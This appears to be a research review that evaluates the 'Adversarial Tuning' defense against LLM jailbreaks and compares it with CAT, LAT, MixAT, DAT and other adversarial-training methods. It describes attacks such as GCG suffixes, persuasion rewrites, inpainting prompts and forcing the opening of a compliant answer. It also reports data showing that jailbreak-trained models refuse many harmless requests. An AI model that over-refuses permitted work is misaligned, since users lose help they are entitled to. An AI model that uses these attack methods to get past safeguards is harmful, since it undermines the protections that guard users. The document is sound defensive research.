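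The limit was 500 steps, so most searches must have run until they hit it. By the keyword count, GCG failed on 46 of the 52 AdvBench requests. If each failure used all 500 steps, the six successes took about 214 steps each:

(467 × 52 − 46 × 500) / 6 ≈ 214

The budget therefore largely restates the failure rate. It does not show how many steps a more patient attacker would need.

The usail-hkust benchmark suggests that more optimization steps and longer suffixes both help the attacker. In its tests on models without added defenses, GCG's judge ASR rose from 8% at 300 steps to 30% at 600. Suffix length had a larger effect, with the rate rising from 2% at 20 tokens, GCG's standard length, to 60% at 70 tokens. Liu and colleagues varied the length only for AutoDAN. A test with longer GCG suffixes would have been valuable, since Fu and colleagues found that training on very short suffixes can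 leave a model vulnerable to long ones.

GCG was also a weak attack in these tests because it stops as soon as an answer contains no refusal phrase, even if the answer is useless. On the undefended Vicuna-13B, it had a keyword ASR of 92.31% on AdvBench but a judge ASR of only 15.38%, which left a defense eight real successes to prevent. TAP ran with a search tree of depth and width 5, instead of the 10 that the benchmark gives as the original setting. The authors did not adapt any of the five attacks to the defense, for example by aiming for a harmful answer that follows the trained opening.

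### Transfer to other models

Liu and colleagues also tested whether one set of adversarial prompts can protect several models. They generated the prompts against Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned seven other models on them, and attacked each with AutoDAN. If this works in general, a developer could run the prompt search once and reuse the prompts.

| Model | ASR before tuning | ASR after tuning |
|---|---|---|
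| Llama-2-13B | 17.31% | 9.62% |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.54% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.46% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 69.23% | 5.77% |
| Vicuna-13B | 84.62% | 3.85% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.92% | 1.92% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 90.38% | 0% |

The rate fell on every model, and on the Vicuna and Qwen models the drop is far too large to be chance. The smallest improvement, from nine requests to five, was on Llama-2-13B, a close relative of the model that supplied the prompts. A drop of four requests is too small to support an explanation of why this model improved least.

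AutoDAN is a good choice of attack in one respect, because it differs from both methods used to generate the training data. But it is only one attack, and the authors do not specify which ASR they used. Vicuna-13B's starting value also differs from the main test, where AutoDAN reached 100% by keywords and 92.31% by the judge. The 84.62% and 3.85% match the values for the shortest group of AutoDAN texts in the length test, so the transfer test may have used only short ones.

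It is also unclear whether the adversarial prompts matter or whether any training on refusals would work as well. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model without safety training, and the paper's link for Qwen leads to a base version too, although the text names the chat version. Almost any set of refusals might help such models. The authors trained a comparison model on plain refusals for only one of the seven models, Vicuna-13B. In the main test, AutoDAN still had a judge ASR of 67.31% after that safety training. The transferred prompts seem to help much more than plain refusals, at least on this model.

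### The hidden-state plots

Liu and colleagues try to explain why the method works by plotting the models' hidden states, the vectors a model computes as it processes a prompt. They gave harmful requests to Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B before and after tuning and used t-SNE, which maps these vectors onto two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbors together. The points from the tuned and untuned models form clearly separate groups, which they take as a sign that tuning improves the models' ability to "process and differentiate harmful inputs".

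The plots show that tuning changed the internal vectors in a consistent way. They contain no harmless requests, so they cannot show that the model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Fine-tuning on cooking questions might also separate the old vectors from the new. The width of the gap is not informative either, since t-SNE does not preserve large distances. A better plot would include plain harmful requests, disguised ones and harmless ones, and show whether tuning moves the disguised requests towards the plain harmful ones.

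### The search for independent tests

No one but its authors seems to have published a test of Adversarial Tuning. Their later benchmark, JailTrickBench, would have been a natural place to test it. According to the usail-hkust conference record, the benchmark covers seven attacks and six defenses in about 354 experiments, which took some 55,000 GPU-hours. But Adversarial Tuning is not among the six defenses, which are the same older methods that appear in its paper. The benchmark cites Adversarial Tuning only as an earlier example of using a language model as a judge.

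The closest related work is Reddy Shada's (2025) master's project at San José State University, *A Hierarchical Two-Stage Adversarial Training Framework for Defending LLMs Against Jailbreak Attacks*. It also uses LoRA to train first against token-level attacks and then against semantic ones. Its second stage has the same abbreviation, AAPR, as the prompt-rewriting loop of Liu and colleagues, but its first stage instead uses gradient-based perturbations and a curriculum (a planned order of training examples). Reddy Shada reports lower attack success on every model tested and better results than Self-Reminder, unlearning and SmoothLLM. This gives some support to the general two-stage idea, but it is not a replication because it does not test the grouped universal suffixes or the original training data.

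A search for "adversarial tuning" can also return work on other methods. *STShield* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, uses the name for one of its training steps. That step perturbs the model's internal representation of a prompt instead of the prompt's words, so the paper's results are not evidence about Liu and colleagues' method.

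## The cost in usefulness and the alternatives

A model that refused every request would get the best possible score in the attack tests, zero, so evaluating a defense also requires testing what the model can still do. Liu and colleagues used five benchmarks: MMLU (factual multiple-choice questions), GSM (school mathematics), BBH (reasoning), TydiQA (questions in several languages) and Codex-Eval (programming). They also name AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, but give no scores for it.

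### Scores on ordinary tasks

The table gives the scores before tuning, after Adversarial Tuning, and after hybrid tuning, a variant that mixes ordinary instructions into the training data.

| Benchmark | Vicuna-13B, before | Vicuna-13B, tuned | Vicuna-13B, hybrid | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, tuned | Llama-2-7B, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.30 | 51.40 | 53.90 | 47.40 | 41.00 | 48.10 |
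| GSM | 33.50 | 31.00 | 22.50 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 22.00 |
| BBH | 46.30 | 45.09 | 47.50 | 3.98 | 1.48 | 39.81 |
| TydiQA | 37.42 | 33.85 | 42.34 | 17.30 | 10.43 | 45.63 |
| Codex-Eval | 1.98 | 0.30 | 37.17 | 14.13 | 12.75 | 23.57 |
| Average | 34.70 | 32.33 | 40.68 | 17.36 | 13.83 | 35.82 |

The paper calls the loss in usefulness from Adversarial Tuning small, which is fair for Vicuna-13B, whose average falls by 2.37 points. Every GSM score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions, so Vicuna's drop on GSM is about five questions. Llama-2-7B loses 3.53 points, a fifth of its original average, and its MMLU score falls by 6.4 points.

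The two simplest fine-tuning baselines raised the average scores slightly. Ordinary safety training raised them to 35.89 on Vicuna-13B and 18.32 on Llama-2-7B, and ordinary adversarial training to 35.00 and 18.13. Training on refusals therefore doesn't have to hurt these scores. SmoothLLM lowered them by 23.24 and 10.03 points, far more than Adversarial Tuning did.

Some of the starting scores look implausibly low. Many BBH questions offer only a few possible answers, so guessing should earn well over 4%. Vicuna-13B scores 1.98 on programming, while the smaller Llama-2-7B scores 14.13. The most likely explanation is that the scoring programs failed to recognize answers in an unexpected format. If so, changes in these scores partly reflect changes in how a model formats its answers.

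### Hybrid tuning

To recover the lost usefulness, Liu and colleagues add selected examples from TULU, a collection of instruction datasets. Let p be an adversarial prompt with safe reply s, and u an ordinary instruction with answer v. The loss is

L = −α · E[log P(s | p)] − (1 − α) · E[log P(v | u)]

where E is an average over the examples of each kind and α sets the weight of the adversarial ones. At α = 0.5 the two kinds count equally. The printed formula lacks the minus signs, and minimizing it as printed would make the good replies less likely. The paper gives no value for α.

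Hybrid tuning raises Vicuna-13B's average from 34.70 to 40.68. The whole gain comes from programming, which rises from 1.98 to 37.17, while the average of the other four benchmarks falls from 42.88 to 41.56. Mathematics drops by 11 points, more than it does with Adversarial Tuning alone.

The model showed no programming ability on the test even before Adversarial Tuning, so the TULU data must have added something new, perhaps just the expected answer format, rather than restored a lost ability. The tenfold rise in Llama-2-7B's BBH score suggests the same. The paper doesn't include a model trained on the TULU examples alone, which would be needed to measure how much the adversarial examples still reduce the model's usefulness.

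The paper also gives no attack results for the hybrid models, so their robustness is unknown. They have better average scores than the other version of each model, which is strongly robust but loses some usefulness. A developer who wants both robustness and usefulness would have to run the attacks on the hybrid models to see whether they provide it.

### Harmless requests that look like jailbreaks

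None of the five benchmarks measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones. School mathematics problems don't look like jailbreaks, so a model can keep its GSM score while refusing to write a villain's monologue for a novelist. *MIXAT*'s method, for example, lowered Llama3-8B's MMLU score only from 60.8 to 59.1 but reduced its compliance on XSTest from 98% to 40%. XSTest consists of 250 harmless requests that a cautious model might mistake for harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

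Adversarial Tuning in its basic form could lead a model to refuse harmless requests, because every training prompt is an attack and every target is a refusal. The data contains no examples of the model answering a harmless role-play request.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of similar training in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They took 5,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, sampled 64 answers to each from the model they wanted to protect, and had three judge models vote on every answer. They kept the prompts that worked sometimes but not always, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on half of these prompts, either the most successful half or a random half.

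The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. The ranges cover the two ways of choosing the half and, for the jailbreak-shaped requests, two test sets.

| Training data | Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) | Refusals of jailbreak-shaped harmless requests | Refusals of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 20–22 | 4.5 |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8 | 28–32 | 4.7 |
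| Jailbreak prompts only | 2–3 | 74–84 | 32–36 |
| Jailbreaks and jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts, 1:1 | 5–8 | 30–51 | 14–17 |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the model refuse most harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and about a third of plain ones. Training on the same number of plain harmless prompts had a much smaller effect, so the jailbreak data caused most of the increase in refusals. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse, refusing 90% to 94% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests.

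Adding harmless prompts in jailbreak style, each with a helpful answer, to the training data restored much of the lost usefulness, but it raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by 3 to 5 percentage points. On a second attack set, WildGuardMix, the success rate was 3.2% before training and under 1% after training on jailbreaks alone. After mixed training it was 2.9% or 4.4%, close to or above the rate before training.

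In the mixed runs, training on the most successful jailbreaks instead of a random half lowered attack success from 7.9% to 5.1%, but raised refusals of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks from 30–40% to 49–51%. Stage two of Adversarial Tuning keeps only high-scoring prompts, so it may have similar effects.

These numbers don't apply directly to Adversarial Tuning, because Gupta and colleagues trained newer models for one pass over the data, whereas Adversarial Tuning makes eight passes per stage and uses refusals that explain their reasons. The explanations might help a model tell the cases apart, but eight passes over only refusals could also make it refuse more. Until someone tests this, it is safer to assume heavy over-refusal.

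Hybrid tuning might not solve the problem, because its added examples are general instructions. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) hardened Llama-3.1-8B with a mix of refusals and ordinary instructions. The hardened model refused none of 100 plain harmless prompts, but it refused more XSTest requests than before, mainly those with fictional or role-play framings. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50. A developer who tries hybrid tuning should therefore include harmless role-play and hypothetical requests in both the training mix and the tests.

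### How other methods find their training inputs

Several other adversarial-training methods share a loss with three terms, which *MIXAT* traces to *HarmBench*:

L = log P(h | p) − log P(s | p) − log P(v | u)

Minimizing the first term makes the harmful reply h less likely, the second makes the safe reply more likely, and the third preserves ordinary answers. Adversarial Tuning uses only the second term, and hybrid tuning adds the third. The methods differ mainly in where the adversarial input p comes from.

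R2D2 is slow because it keeps renewing its GCG suffixes. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids the search over tokens. A language model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and CAT alters those vectors directly. It looks for the change δ that makes the harmful reply most likely, subject to a size limit:

maximize log P(h | E(x) + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the harmful request, and E(x) is its sequence of embeddings. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so the program can follow the gradient instead of trying token swaps. *MIXAT* uses 10 gradient steps per prompt. A full GCG attack in the same paper takes 500 steps with 512 candidate prompts each, or 256,000 in total.

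The altered vectors usually match no real text, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against attacks that people can type. Fu and Wang (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. In a simplified setting like that of the earlier proof about suffix length, they prove an upper bound on the error under a suffix attack that shrinks as the size limit ε in training grows. In that setting, the result links changes to embeddings with robustness to changed inputs.

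Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea to the vectors that the network's hidden layers compute. MixAT rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies from an attack called PAP, then adds a CAT-style change to the embeddings of the rewritten prompt. By default, about half the batches start from rewritten requests and half from plain ones.

### MixAT's comparison

*MIXAT* tested these methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model with weak defenses, using 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. It counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds, and the attacks include the plain request and human-written jailbreaks. This measure is harsher than the averages in the Adversarial Tuning paper. "Rewrites only" means training on PAP prompts without changing the embeddings.

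| Training method | At least one attack succeeds | XSTest compliance | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| LAT, more permissive version | 97.5% | 93.2% | $8 |
| LAT, stricter version | 52.5% | 38.4% | $8 |
| Rewrites only | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

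The paper's text gives 12.5% for MixAT, while the table gives 15%, a difference of one request in 40. The table's figure is the better one because the lower figure matches a repeat test that left out the human-written jailbreaks.

The results support the idea behind Adversarial Tuning's two stages, which is that a defender needs protection against both suffixes and rewrites. R2D2, which trains on suffixes, stopped every GCG attack but let through 65% of the PAP rewrites. After training on rewrites alone, PAP succeeded 2.5% of the time and GCG 55%. MixAT provides most of the protection against both without generating any suffixes, and adding them makes training take nearly eight times as much GPU time on the same type of GPU.

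Small differences in the table mean little. Three MixAT runs that differed only in their random seed had XSTest scores ranging from 62.8% to 88.4%, and three rounds of attacks on the same CAT model had success rates between 40% and 70%. MixAT's lead over CAT is larger than this variation, but Zephyr-7B is the model on which MixAT performs best. On Llama3-8B, XSTest compliance fell to 40%, and at least one attack still succeeded on 25% of requests.

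Adversarial Tuning would probably cost far less than R2D2. The table's prices work out to about $1.50 per A100 hour. At that rate, the 10 to 21 hours estimated earlier for the suffix search would cost $15 to $32, not including stage two, the judge and the fine-tuning. If GCG runs at the slower speed some researchers report, the search would cost about six times as much. Either way, the shared suffixes save money compared with plain GCG but don't make the method cheaper than MixAT.

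### Fixed or renewed prompts

Adversarial Tuning trains on a fixed set of prompts in each stage, whereas MixAT creates new attacks throughout training. To test whether this matters, *MIXAT* also trained "static" versions with attacks generated only on the base model. According to its text, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded was 12.5% for the regular Zephyr-7B and 25% for the static one, and 25% and 52.5% for Llama3-8B. Its tables give slightly different figures, 15% and 25% for Zephyr-7B and 25% and 55% for Llama3-8B.

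The effect on Zephyr-7B is only four or five requests out of 40. It is much larger on Llama3-8B, but there the static model was also less inclined to refuse, complying with 56% of XSTest prompts instead of 40%. Its weakness may come partly from this difference and only partly from outdated attacks.

Adversarial Tuning falls between the two versions of MixAT, but closer to the static one. Its stage-two prompts target the stage-one model, so they are more up to date than anything in static MixAT. However, it never searches for new suffixes after stage one or attacks the final model to collect more training data. The experiment gives a good reason to try a third round, but it doesn't show how much that would help, because static MixAT also freezes its changes to the embeddings, and Adversarial Tuning doesn't use such changes.

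### Ordinary rephrasings

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that newer attacks on the same requests are not enough, because most methods search hard for the worst version of each training prompt but cover too little of the variety of ordinary language. A model may resist an optimized suffix and still answer if someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language.

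Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) samples new prompts from a diffusion language model. Such a model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so DAT gives it the opening of a harmful reply and has it fill in a request that could have led to that reply. DAT samples 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior, keeps the 16 that work best on the target model, and applies CAT to the resulting 1,600 prompts.

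A theorem supports the approach. Let R be the average worst-case loss over natural prompts that lead to harmful replies, and R′ the same average over prompts from the diffusion model. If the loss stays between −M and M, and the two prompt distributions differ by ε on average (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), then

|R − R′| ≤ 2Mε

So a better diffusion model makes R′ a better guide to R. But the paper doesn't measure ε, and keeping only the best 16 of 1,000 prompts changes the distribution the theorem describes.

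Hu and colleagues tested five attacks on 100 harmful requests. For Llama3-8B trained with DAT, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of the requests, compared with 77% to 94% for four earlier defenses. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT with GCG suffixes and 93% for CAT.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from one attack, Inpainting, which uses the same diffusion technique that produced DAT's training prompts. On the other four attacks, MixAT with GCG suffixes did about as well or better. On Llama3-8B, none of them succeeded more than 4% of the time against it, while the highest rate against DAT was 8%. The test therefore shows that earlier defenses miss a large class of fluent prompts, but its comparison of defenses is biased in DAT's favor. DAT also increases over-refusal, lowering XSTest compliance on Llama3-8B from 66% to 46%. *MIXAT* reports 98% for the same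 undefended model, so the two papers must score XSTest differently, and their results aren't comparable.

In one DAT experiment, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behavior stopped 78% of Inpainting attacks, while training on the 16 least effective stopped 39%, at equal compliance. This supports Adversarial Tuning's stage-two filter, though the filter may increase refusals. In another experiment, DAT was trained on the diffusion prompts alone, without the changes to the embeddings. An attack that makes up to 1,000 random edits to a prompt then succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 0% for full DAT. Adversarial Tuning also trains on text alone. Some of its training requests contain random character changes, which might help against this attack, but it was not tested.

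### Recovering after a bad start

More varied prompts do not fix another weakness in the replies. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) forced models to begin with the first few words of a compliant answer, and a DAT-trained Qwen2.5-14B then refused much less often. Training on a fixed refusal teaches a model to start and continue a refusal, but gives it no direct practice in refusing after it has started to comply.

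In their method, the attacked model generates its own answer. A frozen copy of the model, which is given only the undisguised request and sometimes an instruction to refuse, provides the target probabilities for each token. They generate new attacks in every round and report lower attack success than DAT on two models, with some over-refusal remaining.

The criticism also applies to Adversarial Tuning, because its loss covers only the tokens of GPT-4's safe reply. Anyone who runs an open model can force the opening words of its answer, and Liu and colleagues did not test this attack.

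### Why no ranking is possible

*MIXAT* and Hu and colleagues both cite Adversarial Tuning, but neither tests it. Liu and colleagues in turn cite the papers that introduced R2D2 and CAT without using either method as a baseline. The studies also use different requests, judges and attack settings.

The results overlap only for AutoDAN attacks on Llama-3-8B. In the transfer test, Adversarial Tuning's data reduced AutoDAN's success rate on this model to zero. CAT, LAT and MixAT also reached zero in MixAT's tests, but for 82.5% of the requests, at least one other attack broke the CAT model.
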